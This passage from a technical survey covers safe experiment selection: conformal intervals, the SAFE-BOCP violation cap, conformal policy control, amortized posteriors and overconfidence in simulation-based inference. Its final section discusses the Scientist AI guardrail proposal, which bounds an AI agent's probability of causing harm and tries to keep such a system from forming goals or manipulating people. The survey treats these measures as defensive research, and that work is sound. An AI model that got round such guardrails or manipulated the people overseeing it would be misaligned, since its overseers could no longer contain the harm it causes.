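In the methods above, the search proposes a design and conformal prediction then computes an interval for it. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) also uses conformal sets to choose the experiments. It changes a Gaussian process's predictions so that values inside the conformal set have a total probability of 1 − α. Any standard rule for choosing experiments can use the changed predictions. The rule behaves as it would with the original predictions when α = 1, and stays closer to regions where the conformal sets should be valid when α is smaller.

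The conformal sets depend on the likelihood ratio, which depends on where the search will go, which depends on the conformal sets. To solve this circular problem, Stanton and colleagues simulated the search, trained a classifier to tell simulated designs from past experiments, converted its output into a likelihood ratio, and repeated these steps with the new ratio.

In two synthetic problems with 20 inputs, the standard Gaussian process looked reasonably well calibrated on randomly held-out data, but its coverage varied widely on the experiments that the search chose. The conformal version's coverage stayed close to its target on both, and it found good values about as quickly. It again improved coverage on the chosen experiments without slowing the search in a test that ranked drug-like molecules by how strongly they bind to a dopamine receptor.

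Stanton and colleagues set a loose error target, α = 1/√n, which is still 10 per cent after 100 experiments. Their search rule favoured experiments with high upper bounds and had no safety constraint. They acknowledge that the coverage theorem doesn't apply after the first round. Prinster and colleagues later proved a theorem that covers subsequent rounds when the sampling probabilities are known, but Stanton and colleagues had to estimate theirs.

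### Should the verdict depend on who proposed the run?

Suppose two chemists propose the same hot reactor run, with a predicted safety margin of 14 degrees. One drew it at random from the usual mix of cool and hot runs, and the other found it with a search that favours hot runs. Both use the same model and the same 19 calibration runs. The conformal certifier certifies the first chemist's run, with a lower bound of 3 degrees on the margin, but does not certify the second's, even though the reactor would reach the same temperature in both cases.

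Fannjiang and Listgarten describe this as a difference between frequentist and Bayesian uncertainty. A Bayesian posterior depends on the prior, the model and the data, not on how somebody came to propose the run, so both chemists get the same answer. A frequentist guarantee concerns how often a procedure fails. If the model tends to overestimate the margins of hot runs, a procedure that proposes mostly hot runs will fail more often unless it uses a larger deduction.

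The disagreement depends on whether the chemist trusts the prior. If the prior and the noise model are correct, the posterior already accounts for all the information used in the search, and choosing the run with the best prediction introduces no bias. If either is wrong, the search can select the runs whose predictions are most overoptimistic, and the posterior won't reveal the error. Fannjiang and Listgarten note that Bayesian uncertainty generally comes with no guarantee about the true value. Approximate Bayesian networks have failed in data gaps and on shifted data, so it would be hard to rely on their posteriors alone.

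With the frequentist answer, a safety review's verdict depends on the stated design distribution, so a laboratory could get a run approved by describing an aggressive search as a gentle one. An inspector would therefore have to examine the search software as well as the protocol. Even if the description is honest, the guarantee is an average over everything the search might have proposed.

Fannjiang and Listgarten leave open which kind of uncertainty is most useful for design. They advise against using conformal intervals to decide on individual proteins and consider them more suitable for choosing a search method or its settings. In the fluorescence tests, for example, predicted brightness increased with λ for both colours. For blue, the lower end of the interval also exceeded the true brightness of a natural parent protein more and more often, up to λ = 6. For red, this happened less often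 once λ went above 2, because uncertainty grew faster than predicted brightness. If brightness were a safety margin, a designer who looked only at the predictions would have had reason to search more aggressively for red, even though the lower bounds were a reason not to.

A laboratory using the method this way should choose λ before it looks at the data for the real search. If it tries several values on the same data and keeps the one with the best lower bounds, that choice becomes part of the search, and the weights must account for it too.

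## Can the share of unsafe experiments be controlled while a search runs?

The conformal methods in the previous section need to know how likely the search was to propose each experiment. SAFE-BOCP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does not need this information. It checks whether each experiment was safe, counts the violations, and makes the lower confidence bound more conservative when they occur too often. This keeps the share of violations within the cap described in the first section.

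### From violations to β

The simplest version assumes noise-free readings. The user chooses the number of experiments T, the largest acceptable share of unsafe ones α, and an update rate η. After experiment t, the error signal eₜ is 1 if the measured margin is negative and 0 otherwise. A running number D, the excess violation rate, then changes by

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + \eta\,(e_t - a).$$

A violation raises D by η(1 − a), and a safe experiment lowers it by ηa. The internal target a is a little stricter than α:

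$$a = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-D_1}{\eta}\right).$$

The excess determines how many standard deviations the certifier subtracts from the predicted margin:

$$\beta_t = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\min(\max(D_t,0),1)}{2}\right),$$

where F is the standard normal distribution function. If D is zero or negative, β is 0. At D = 0.95, β is 1.96. Once D reaches 1, β is infinite, so only the seed set passes. Within the safe set, SAFE-BOCP chooses the next experiment in the same way as SafeOpt.

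Suppose a chemist plans 100 reactor runs, allows 10 per cent of them to overheat, and sets η = 2 and D₁ = 0. The internal target is (10 − 1 − 0.5)/99 = 0.086. The table shows what happens if the first run overheats and the later ones don't.

| Run | Excess D before the run | β | Runs that the certifier allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 | any with a predicted margin of at least zero |
| 2 | 1.83 | infinite | seed set only |
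| 3 | 1.66 | infinite | seed set only |
| 4 | 1.48 | infinite | seed set only |
| 5 | 1.31 | infinite | seed set only |
| 6 | 1.14 | infinite | seed set only |
| 7 | 0.97 | 2.17 | lower bound of at least zero |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.28 | lower bound of at least zero |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | lower bound of at least zero |
| 13 | −0.06 | 0 | any with a predicted margin of at least zero |

After one early violation, the next five runs return to the seed set. A later violation has less effect because the safe runs before it have lowered D below zero. β rises only to 2.17 if the first violation comes at run 6, and it stays at 0 if the first violation comes at run 12 or later.

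### Why the cap holds

The proof depends on what happens when D reaches 1. From then on, the search runs only seed experiments, which are safe, so D falls until it drops below 1. The highest value D can reach therefore comes from a violation that happens when D is just under 1:

$$D_{t+1} < 1 + \eta\,(1-a).$$

Summing the changes in D shows that the share of violations over the whole search is (D_{T+1} − D₁)/(ηT) + a. Zhang and colleagues chose the internal target so that substituting the upper limit on D into this expression gives exactly α. In the example, D stays below 2.83, so the share is strictly below 2.83/200 + 0.086 = 0.10, and at most nine of the 100 runs can overheat.

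The argument requires a correct reading after each experiment and a seed set that the laboratory can always go back to. It doesn't depend on the kernel, the RKHS norm or the accuracy of σ. The cap still holds even if deposits build up in the reactor and change q during the search, as long as the seed runs remain safe.

Zhang and colleagues used only Gaussian processes, but the same proof would hold if μ and σ came from a deep ensemble. This guarantee is therefore easier to obtain than any other for neural networks used in a search.

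A poor σ would still affect how the method behaves. β exceeds 3 only when D is above 0.997, so in practice it is either between 0 and 3 or infinite. The five networks in the earlier example agreed so closely that refusing the run ten units beyond the data would have required β above 28. With an ensemble like that, SAFE-BOCP would approve such runs until violations forced it back to the seed set.

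### What the guarantee leaves open

SAFE-BOCP becomes cautious only after violations have exceeded the budget. While they are within budget, β is 0 and the certifier uses only the mean prediction. In the first reactor example, every feed rate would then pass, as it did under HdSafeBO's optimistic rule. SafeOpt's selection rule would pick the feed rate farthest from the one already measured, unless the first yield was already exceptional.

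The chemist can start more cautiously by setting D₁ to 0.95, which makes β 1.96 for the first run. This also loosens the internal target slightly, to 0.091. But each safe run lowers D by 0.18, so β is back at 0 after six safe runs.

The cap also counts repeated seed runs as experiments, so it does not limit the share of new experiments that are unsafe. Suppose the model is so bad that every new run it approves overheats. Violations could then occur at runs 1, 7, 19, 31, 42, 54, 66, 77 and 89, with seed runs in between. The share of unsafe experiments would be 9 per cent, within the promised limit of 10 per cent, even though the certifier was wrong about every new run it approved.

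Violations can also cluster. After 91 safe runs, D is about −15.6, and the last nine runs could all overheat without raising β above 0. A Gaussian process would probably learn from the first few failures and avoid similar settings, but the guarantee doesn't require this.

Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any α above zero, but the proof needs a positive internal target, so the allowed number of violations, Tα, must be more than 1 + (1 − D₁)/η, or 1.5 in the example. With an allowance of one violation in 100 runs, the internal target is −0.005, so safe runs now raise D. The cap still holds, but the first violation permanently returns the search to the seed set, which ends exploration.

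The guarantee fails with an allowance of half a violation, which in practice means none, because the first run goes ahead with β = 0 and exceeds the limit if it overheats. With a lower update rate, the guarantee can fail even when the allowance is larger. At η = 0.2 and an allowance of three violations in 100 runs, the first five runs could all overheat before the search returned to the seed set. SAFE-BOCP therefore can't match SafeOpt's guarantee of no violations, whatever its settings.

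### Noisy readings

If the thermometer is noisy, a run that overheated may look safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a run as a violation whenever its measured margin is below a buffer ω. An unsafe run can escape the count only if the noise raises its reading by at least ω, so they choose ω to make this unlikely over the whole search:

$$\Pr(\text{noise} \ge \omega) \le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}.$$

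The cap then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 runs, δ = 0.1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one degree, ω is 3.1 degrees. Safe runs within about three degrees of the limit will often count against the budget, which slows the search near the limit, where the best yields often are.

The seed runs need a margin well above ω. If the only seed run peaks one degree below the limit, most of its readings will count as violations even though the run is safe. D will keep rising, and the search may never leave the seed set. The published proof depends on the assumption that returning to the seed set always gives an error signal of zero, which is false in this case. The cap on true violations still holds because seed runs are safe.

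The noise can have any distribution, provided the user knows an upper limit on how often it exceeds each value. Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate this limit from samples of the noise. For the 100 runs above, the allowed chance per run is about 0.1 per cent. Their formula requires over 1.3 million samples to estimate such a small probability with 95 per cent confidence, so a chemist would do better to rely on the thermometer's specification.

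### How it compared with SafeOpt

The synthetic tests used a constraint function with one input and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 experiments and reached about 83 per cent of the best possible value. SAFE-BOCP, with a 10 per cent allowance for violations, reached 84.5 per cent. If a user has good reason to trust the kernel and the norm bound, a gain of about 1.5 points hardly justifies accepting violations.

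The comparison changed when Zhang and colleagues gave both methods a length-scale three times too long. In runs of 50 experiments, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30 per cent for much of the search, although its target was zero. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30 per cent limit throughout. It also found better settings, reaching 97.5 per cent of the optimum by experiment 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5 per cent by experiment 25.

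With noisy readings and the same wrong length-scale, SafeOpt kept the violation rate within 10 per cent reliably enough only when the noise was large, even though its norm bound was ten times the true norm under the correct kernel. More noise helped because β increases with noise in SafeOpt's formula. SAFE-BOCP met the requirement at every noise level.

They also tested both methods on film recommendations, where a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe, and on a simulated chemical reactor with two settings, temperature and acidity. The true norm for the film task is unknown, so SafeOpt used a bound of 3, and it recommended some unsafe films. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within each allowed limit. In the reactor, SafeOpt again met the requirement only when measurement noise was large, while SAFE-BOCP met it at all noise levels.

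In the reactor test, an experiment counted as "unsafe" if its selectivity, the share of converted material that becomes the desired product, fell below its yield. This rule concerns product quality, so the test provides little evidence about accidents. None of the tests used a neural network. The proof covers neural networks, but it is unknown how quickly a search with an ensemble of them would find good experiments under this rule.

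### Setting the limit beforehand

*Conformal Policy Control*, by several of the researchers behind the conformal design methods, sets its limit before the new search begins. It starts from a trusted policy, whose average violation rate must already be at or below α. A policy is a rule that gives each possible experiment a probability of being proposed, such as a laboratory's usual mix of cool and hot reactor runs. An optimized policy, which may come from a neural network, proposes experiments with higher expected yields but an unknown violation rate.

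The method mixes the two by limiting how much more often the new policy may propose any experiment:

$$\pi_c(x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(x),\; c\,\pi_{\text{trusted}}(x)\big).$$

As c increases, the mixed policy moves from the trusted policy to the optimized one. To choose c, the method reweights the trusted policy's past runs to estimate how often the mixed policy would cause a violation. The estimate also includes one imaginary unsafe run with the highest possible weight. The method tries values of c from smallest to largest and stops before the first one whose estimate exceeds α. It follows this order because picking whichever c looked best would favour values whose risk the data happened to underestimate.

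For example, the trusted policy proposes 80 per cent cool and 20 per cent hot runs, and the optimized policy reverses these shares. The chemist has 100 past runs under the trusted policy, 80 cool and 20 hot. Three of the hot runs overheated and none of the cool ones did. If the mixed policy proposes a share h of hot runs, each past hot run gets a weight of h/0.2 = 5h, and the estimated risk is

$$\frac{(3+1)\times 5h}{100+5h}.$$

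This stays at or below 10 per cent up to h = 0.51, where c is about 1.05. The chemist may therefore raise the share of hot runs from 20 to 51 per cent, but not to 80. Without the imaginary run, the limit would have been 67 per cent.

This calculation uses neither μ nor σ, so a badly overconfident network can't distort it. But the method doesn't assess whether an individual run is safe. A hot run that will overheat is as likely to be accepted as one that won't, because acceptance depends only on how often each policy proposes hot runs. *Conformal Policy Control* acknowledges that an average guarantee is less informative about a single action. The method does keep the search away from unfamiliar experiments, since a solvent that the trusted policy almost never proposes remains rare under the mixed policy.

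The guarantee also has an extra term. If a violation counts as 1 and a safe run as 0, the average rate is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the average relative change in c when one calibration run is swapped for another. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed limit is 19 per cent instead of 10. With few calibration runs, c can be quite sensitive. If four hot runs had overheated instead of three, the reactor limit would have fallen from 51 to 41 per cent hot runs. Like the earlier multi-round method, the experiments also used approximate weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

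The biomolecular experiments in *Conformal Policy Control* used Ehrlich functions, which are artificial test functions that imitate the structure of sequence design. Each candidate was a string of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, so there were about 10⁴⁸ possibilities. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a string infeasible, much as cells can't produce some protein sequences. The trusted policy was a small language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm. Twenty rounds of further training on the scores of its own proposals produced the optimized policies.

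Without control, the share of proposed strings that were infeasible soon rose above 80 per cent. The method brought this share to the chosen levels (α) while scores continued to improve. When α was above 0.6, the search did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. The result is useful because the space is far too large to list every candidate, as SafeOpt requires. But allowing more than 60 per cent of experiments to be unsafe makes sense only when a violation does no harm beyond wasting an evaluation.

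In a smaller test with two settings, the researchers compared the method with a version of the boundary-exploration approach described earlier that uses a classifier to predict feasibility. On its own, that approach exceeded the 40 per cent limit with all three configurations of its sampling rule that the researchers tried. With the cap on its proposals, violations stayed well below 40 per cent, and the search found comparable or better values.

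### When nobody can observe the violation

SAFE-BOCP needs a measurement after every experiment that shows whether the experiment was safe. No such measurement is available when safety means doing no worse than an existing treatment. A patient who receives a new drug can't also receive the standard one under the same conditions, so nobody observes how the standard drug would have worked for that patient.

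Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, replace the missing outcome with a conformal upper bound. They train a model on past patients who received standard care and use other such patients to set a bound U that the standard outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. If Y is the outcome under the new treatment and ω now stands for the tolerated loss, the margin is

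$$q = Y - U + \omega.$$

Suppose the new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 13 points. The model predicts a reduction of 10 under standard care, the conformal bound is 16, and the tolerance is 2. The margin is 13 − 16 + 2 = −1, so the case counts as a violation, even though the new drug probably lowered the patient's blood pressure more than standard care would have. SAFE-BOCP then runs as before, with standard care as the fallback treatment.

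Because the bound sometimes fails, the search must use a stricter allowance, α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε). For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.04. If a comparison used four estimated outcomes, each with ε = 0.01, the allowance would be about 0.01.

These small allowances conflict with SAFE-BOCP's minimum number of violations. Avery and colleagues motivate their method with a blood-pressure trial in which 1 per cent of patients may do worse than the tolerance allows. With ε = 0.005 and the update rate of 0.2 that they use in their experiments, the internal target is positive only if the trial has at least about 1,200 patients.

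The method was tested on film ratings and on a chemical-reaction simulator, which made it possible to compute the missing outcomes. With α = 0.1, violations stayed below the limit, while an unconstrained search went far above it. Only a few of the violations that the method counted were real, so it was more cautious than necessary. When the prediction model was poor, the search returned to standard care more often, but violations still stayed within the limit. They exceeded it when past patients differed from new ones and the weights didn't correct properly for the difference.

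Avery and colleagues state their guarantee as a probability for each treatment decision, but the SAFE-BOCP part of the proof limits only the average over the run. All patients in a trial share the same calibration data, so if those data happen to give bounds that are too low, the method will miss violations throughout the trial.

### Which harms suit a cap?

A cap works best when the maximum loss from each violation is small and known. This is true of the cell cultures in the first section, off-specification batches, peptides that cannot be synthesized, and poor film recommendations. The user can multiply the allowance by the maximum loss per violation and decide whether the search is worth it.

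If harms vary in size, a severity score between 0 and 1 could replace the 0-or-1 error signal. SAFE-BOCP's proof would still hold, because a violation would raise D by no more than before. The cap would apply to average severity and would still allow several violations of maximum severity, so the user must be able to tolerate those.

The harm must also show up before the next experiment. If a toxicity assay takes two weeks and the laboratory runs two experiments a day, 28 experiments finish before the first result arrives. All 28 could be toxic, even if only ten unsafe experiments are allowed. This kind of control is therefore unsuitable for slow harms, such as corrosion, chemical sensitization or side effects that appear months later, unless the laboratory waits for each result.

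A violation also mustn't prevent the search from returning to safety. If overheating damages the cooling system, a feed rate that used to be safe may no longer be, and the proof can then no longer rely on its seed set. A fire or an explosion may destroy the laboratory, which would rule out the remaining safe experiments needed to bring the average down.

Controlling the share of unsafe experiments is a poor fit when violations injure people, even if the injuries are visible at once and limited in size. The average violation rate doesn't show who is harmed. For example, all the violations in a trial could fall on patients with kidney disease. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is insufficient for most high-risk applications, including medicine. A trial would also need limits on severity, rules for stopping early and separate checks for vulnerable groups.

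A laboratory can sometimes set separate limits for tolerable and intolerable harm. Suppose the product spoils above 150 °C, but the reactor becomes dangerous only above 180 °C. The chemist can use SAFE-BOCP for the lower limit and LoSBO, the slope-based method described earlier, for the higher one. In the earlier example, LoSBO certified feed rates within 0.95 ml/min of a run that peaked at 130 °C. With the limit at 180 °C, it can use the same run to certify everything within 2.45 ml/min. SAFE-BOCP can then search this wider range, spoiling a few batches. Its proof still holds when candidates are removed from the safe set, as long as the seed runs remain, and the protection against a dangerous temperature no longer depends on counting accidents.

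## Can an amortized posterior serve as the certifier?

The certifiers described so far do their calculations after the chemist's readings arrive. With an amortized posterior, most of the computation happens beforehand. Someone writes a program that generates simulated reactors, trains a neural network on a very large number of them, and then gives the network the readings from the real reactor. The network estimates the posterior in a single forward pass, which takes a fraction of a second. The method is called *amortized* because many later uses share the large amount of computation spent on training.

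### Learning from invented reactors

Training repeats one simple step. The program draws a constraint function q from a prior, simulates some noisy readings of it as a data set D, and picks another experiment x with a reading z that the network doesn't see. The network predicts a distribution for z, and training adjusts the weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat p(z \mid x, D)\big],$$

where the average runs over invented functions, data sets and experiments. No network can score higher than the exact posterior prediction. The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact and the predicted distribution, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical.

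The user only has to simulate, so the prior can be any distribution that a program can sample. A chemist could include reactors whose coolant boils at an unknown feed rate, which would be awkward to express as a kernel. The simulator also produces the true margin behind each noisy reading, so the network can learn to predict q(x) itself, or just whether it is negative.

This objective has a weakness for a certifier because it averages over problems. Suppose that in 1 per cent of the invented problems the network predicts the right mean but only half the correct standard deviation. This lowers its log probability by 0.81 on each of those problems but lowers the average score by only 0.008, which would be easy to miss. On those problems, a certifier with β = 2 subtracts only one correct standard deviation, so an experiment that it only just approves has a 16 per cent chance of being unsafe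 instead of 2.3 per cent.

Neural processes, from 2018, were an early form of this idea. A small network turns each past experiment and its reading into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists summarizes the data. A second network takes the summary and a new experiment and outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Training maximizes the log probability of held-out readings from the same function. Some versions add a random variable shared by all experiments, so that predictions at different settings can vary together. These versions maximize a lower bound on the log probability instead. Averaging can blur details, including a single alarming reading, so later versions use a transformer, which compares the new experiment with each past one.

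Prior-fitted networks are transformers trained with the objective above, using only synthetic data sets drawn from a chosen prior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that they are appealing because standard methods such as variational inference must be run from scratch on every new data set, while a prior-fitted network is pretrained once and then reused. The best-known example is TabPFN, a network for tabular data whose prior covers many possible causal graphs.

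GFlowNets (generative flow networks) build an object step by step, for example a causal graph, one arrow at a time. The aim is to produce each object τ with a probability proportional to a reward R(τ). If the reward is the prior probability of τ times the likelihood of the data, the network samples from the posterior. When each object can arise in only one way, a common training loss is

$$\big(\log Z + \log P(\tau) - \log R(\tau)\big)^2,$$

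where P(τ) is the network's probability of building τ and Z is a constant that it also learns. If the loss is zero for every object, P is exactly the posterior. But training computes the loss only for objects that it has tried. A theory that fits the data and predicts an explosion can be missing from the samples because the network never built it. In the basic version, new readings also change the reward, so the network needs more training after each experiment unless it takes the data as an input.

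### A policy for choosing safe experiments

*Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) also amortizes the choice of the next experiment. The goal is to learn a function f over the whole safe region, whereas SafeOpt looks for the maximum of f. The network takes the past readings of f and q and the number of experiments left, and outputs the next experiment.

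They trained it on functions drawn from Gaussian processes, each approximated by a sum of 100 cosines so that the program could evaluate it quickly at any point. The prior for q made the centre of the space likely to be safe, and each simulated search began with readings from there. The network then ran a whole search on the invented pair of functions, and training increased the average of

$$-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\max\big(\gamma,\ \Pr(z_t<0 \mid \text{earlier readings})\big),$$

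divided by the number of readings. Here y is a reading of f and z a reading of q, and a Gaussian process computes both probabilities. The first term rewards readings that the earlier ones did not predict. The second rewards a low risk, but only down to γ, which they set at 5 per cent.

Under this objective, greater uncertainty about a candidate's result can offset a higher risk, whereas SafeOpt limits the risk itself. Suppose one candidate's result has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its risk is 5 per cent, while another candidate, in unexplored territory, has a standard deviation of 1 and a risk of 50 per cent. The unexplored candidate gains ln 10 on the first term and loses ln 10 on the second, so the two score the same. Reducing a risk below 5 per cent also doesn't improve the score, although such risks add up over a run.

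Li and colleagues tested the policy five times on each of five tasks. Two artificial functions and an aerodynamics data set had two settings each, a set of engine measurements had three, and a simulated high-pressure fluid system had seven. On every task, more than 95 per cent of the experiments were safe. The engine task limited exhaust temperature, and only about half of its space was safe, so the policy did far better than guessing. The final models of f were about as accurate as those from a safe Gaussian-process search, though slightly less accurate on one artificial function and the fluid system.

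The policy was 10 to 600 times faster than the methods based on Gaussian processes or prior-fitted networks. For the fluid system, it took under 0.1 seconds per experiment, while a normally fast Gaussian-process method took 8.4 seconds. Training took between 2.5 and 12 hours, and the time saved over a standard Gaussian process would exceed this after about 9 to 15 tasks of five runs each. The speed is valuable on an engine test bench that needs an answer immediately, but saving eight seconds makes almost no difference to a chemist whose assay takes a day.

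Seven settings is more than most safe searches have handled, but these seven were recent values of only two physical controls, engine speed and an actuation signal. The researchers also centred the prior's length-scales on plausible values for this system, which required some knowledge of it before the first reading.

The policy is not a certifier in the sense used so far, because it outputs an experiment without a margin or a probability. A safety reviewer therefore can't use it to check a protocol that somebody else proposed. It also always outputs an experiment, whereas SafeOpt stops expanding its safe set when no new point passes.

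A policy trained on Gaussian-process samples inherits the assumptions of the Gaussian process but does not compute its bound. In most of these tests, the training functions had length-scales of at least 0.2 times the range of each setting. For a feed rate between 0 and 10 ml/min, that is at least 2 ml/min, so a reactor whose temperature jumps within 0.1 ml/min would practically never appear in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee, but argue that existing guarantees need well-chosen kernel settings in advance, which real applications rarely have. This is fair, since SafeOpt with a hand-picked β has no guarantee either. The policy also learned from a range of length-scales, so it does not depend on one guess. But a SafeOpt user can state the assumption, compute the resulting lower bound and raise β if in doubt, while the policy's user can only retrain.

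### Prior-fitted networks in larger searches

A prior-fitted network predicts a distribution for any experiment, so it could serve as the certifier. Li and colleagues included two such baselines, one pretrained on their own Gaussian-process functions and the other TabPFN. Both certified an experiment if they predicted at least a 95 per cent probability that it was safe. They performed comparably to Gaussian processes on the aerodynamics and engine data. On the two artificial functions, they either learned f poorly or ran unsafe experiments.

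Neither baseline could run on the fluid system, because scoring its million candidates needed more memory than the machine had. Splitting the candidates into batches should avoid this, since each prediction depends only on the past readings and the candidate itself. The computing time would still grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

*Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that prior-fitted networks commonly handle only a few test points at once. It avoids the list of candidates by training a generator to output the location of the function's optimum directly. This suits a high-dimensional search, but the generator doesn't predict how safe the proposed experiment is, so a separate model would have to certify it. *Anisotropic Trust Region Warping for Prior-Data Fitted Networks in Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) pairs prior-fitted networks with trust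 regions, which are local search boxes like the one in HdSafeBO. Even excellent search results from such methods would be weak evidence about their lower bounds, as they were for infinitely wide networks.

### A wrong prior, imperfect training and unfamiliar data

An amortized certifier can fail because the prior excludes the real function. If the coolant never boils in any of the invented reactors, even the exact posterior will assign high probability to a smooth temperature rise. More training only brings the network closer to this wrong answer. A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel has the same problem.

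Imperfect training is a separate source of error. It makes the network's posterior differ from the exact posterior even for reactors that the prior covers. The chemist can measure this error because simulating reactors takes very little compute. If the certifier approves 100,000 experiments on new simulated reactors and none is unsafe, its false-approval rate on such reactors is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

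The chemist can also simulate entire searches and raise β until, say, only 1 per cent of them contain an unsafe experiment. This corrects for the search's tendency to select overestimated margins, without the likelihood ratios that conformal methods need. An ensemble trained on a hundred real readings doesn't allow such a test. But the 1 per cent is an average over simulated reactors, and the rate for the real reactor may be far higher, as it was for the worst function in the SafeOpt tests by Fiedler and colleagues.

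The real data can also be unlike any simulated data set, even when the prior includes the real reactor. For example, the chemist may have 300 readings when training never used more than 100, or all the readings may come from one corner of the space. A Gaussian process would apply the same formulas to these data, but the network has to extrapolate. As with ordinary networks far from their data, nothing makes its σ return to the prior value. Testing on simulated reactors can't reveal this error unless the simulation includes such data sets, and it can't reveal a wrong prior at all. To detect a wrong prior, the laboratory needs real readings, which it could also use to correct the intervals conformally.

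### Overconfidence when the simulator is right

Research on simulation-based inference shows how large a problem imperfect inference can be by itself. Many sciences have simulators that are easy to run forwards but hard to invert. A chemist might be able to simulate a reactor's temperature for any heat-transfer coefficient but have no formula for the probability of the observed temperatures given that coefficient. Simulation-based methods estimate the posterior over the simulator's parameters θ from simulated pairs of parameters and observations x.

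Neural posterior estimation uses the objective from the start of this section, with θ as the quantity to predict. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matching pairs, where x came from a simulation with θ, from shuffled ones. The best possible classifier outputs

$$d(\theta,x)=\frac{p(\theta,x)}{p(\theta,x)+p(\theta)\,p(x)},$$

and d/(1 − d) is then the posterior density of θ divided by its prior density. If d is 0.9, the observation has made that value nine times as probable. If the correct output is 0.1 and the classifier gives 0.01, it understates the posterior density by a factor of 11. When that value is a dangerously low heat-transfer coefficient, the certifier will nearly ignore it.

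Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested these two methods, along with versions that refine the posterior over several rounds and older methods without neural networks. The tests took months of computation and covered seven benchmarks, ranging from a toy problem to gravitational waves. They measured the coverage of regions of parameter values rather than intervals. Every method could produce overconfident posteriors. They assumed that the simulator was correct and drew the test observations from it, so neither a wrong prior nor unfamiliar data can explain the overconfidence.

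They also argue that accuracy scores can hide the problem. In their illustration, one approximate posterior is too narrow and another is too wide, yet both get the same score on a standard measure of closeness to the exact posterior. The too-wide one is far better for a certifier. Coverage has limits too, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage.

Averaging the posteriors of several networks raised coverage in the tests. The average keeps every parameter value to which at least one network gives substantial probability, so it tends to be wider than the individual posteriors.

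*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops two further repairs. One of them, balancing, penalizes the classifier during training when its average outputs on matching and shuffled pairs don't sum to 1. The best possible classifier meets this condition, which can be checked by multiplying d by its denominator and integrating. A classifier that always outputs ½ also meets it and leaves the prior unchanged, so the condition doesn't force the network to be more confident than what it has learned justifies. In the experiments, balanced methods were often either close to calibrated or underconfident.

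His other repair uses Bayesian neural networks with a prior designed for this task. It needs no penalty and works with few simulations, which helps when each one takes a lot of computation. It was less overconfident than similar methods without Bayesian networks. The evidence for both repairs is experimental, so a certifier built on them would still need testing on its own simulated reactors, and neither repair can correct a simulator that leaves out boiling.

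### Bounding harm over many theories

The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal would need a posterior over whole theories of how the world works, not just over one constraint function. Bengio and colleagues also intend the system to help with research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. To keep it from developing goals, they suggest training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or restricting it to counterfactual questions, which would limit its influence on the events it predicts. These measures address whether the system would try to manipulate anyone, but its risk estimates could still be wrong.

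Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how a guardrail could bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is true. They use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible as the bound. Suppose a chemist considers three theories about a reactor at 7 ml/min, all equally probable at first.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of overheating |
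|---|---|---|
| The coolant stays liquid | 90% | 1% |
| The coolant boils above 6.5 ml/min | 8% | 60% |
| The feed decomposes above 6.5 ml/min | 2% | 95% |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is 7.6 per cent, so a guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 10 per cent would approve the run. The bound instead ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. With α = 0.03, it keeps the first two theories in the table and drops decomposition. The highest risk among the remaining theories is 60 per cent, so the guardrail rejects the run.

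The theorem guarantees that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, α = 0.03 is low enough for δ = 0.1. The proof uses the fact that when the data come from the true theory, one divided by that theory's posterior probability does not increase on average. The chance that this posterior ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. As long as it doesn't fall that far, the true theory stays in the set, so the maximum is at least as high as the true risk.

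Like SafeOpt's, this guarantee covers the whole run and allows earlier results to influence later experiments. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed distribution, but a search doesn't produce such data, and the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

The assumption about the prior is as demanding as SafeOpt's norm bound. The true theory must be on a countable list, and the user needs a lower bound on its prior probability to choose α. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then δ = 0.05 requires α below 4 × 10⁻³². A false theory with the same prior would then stay in the set for about 100 experiments, even if each experiment halved its probability relative to the true theory. Some false theories may never leave the set, such as one in which the reactor explodes only at a feed rate that nobody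 has tried. Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution as an open problem.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated choice among ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determined which features produced a reward, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible rules, few enough that the posterior could be computed exactly. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices each.

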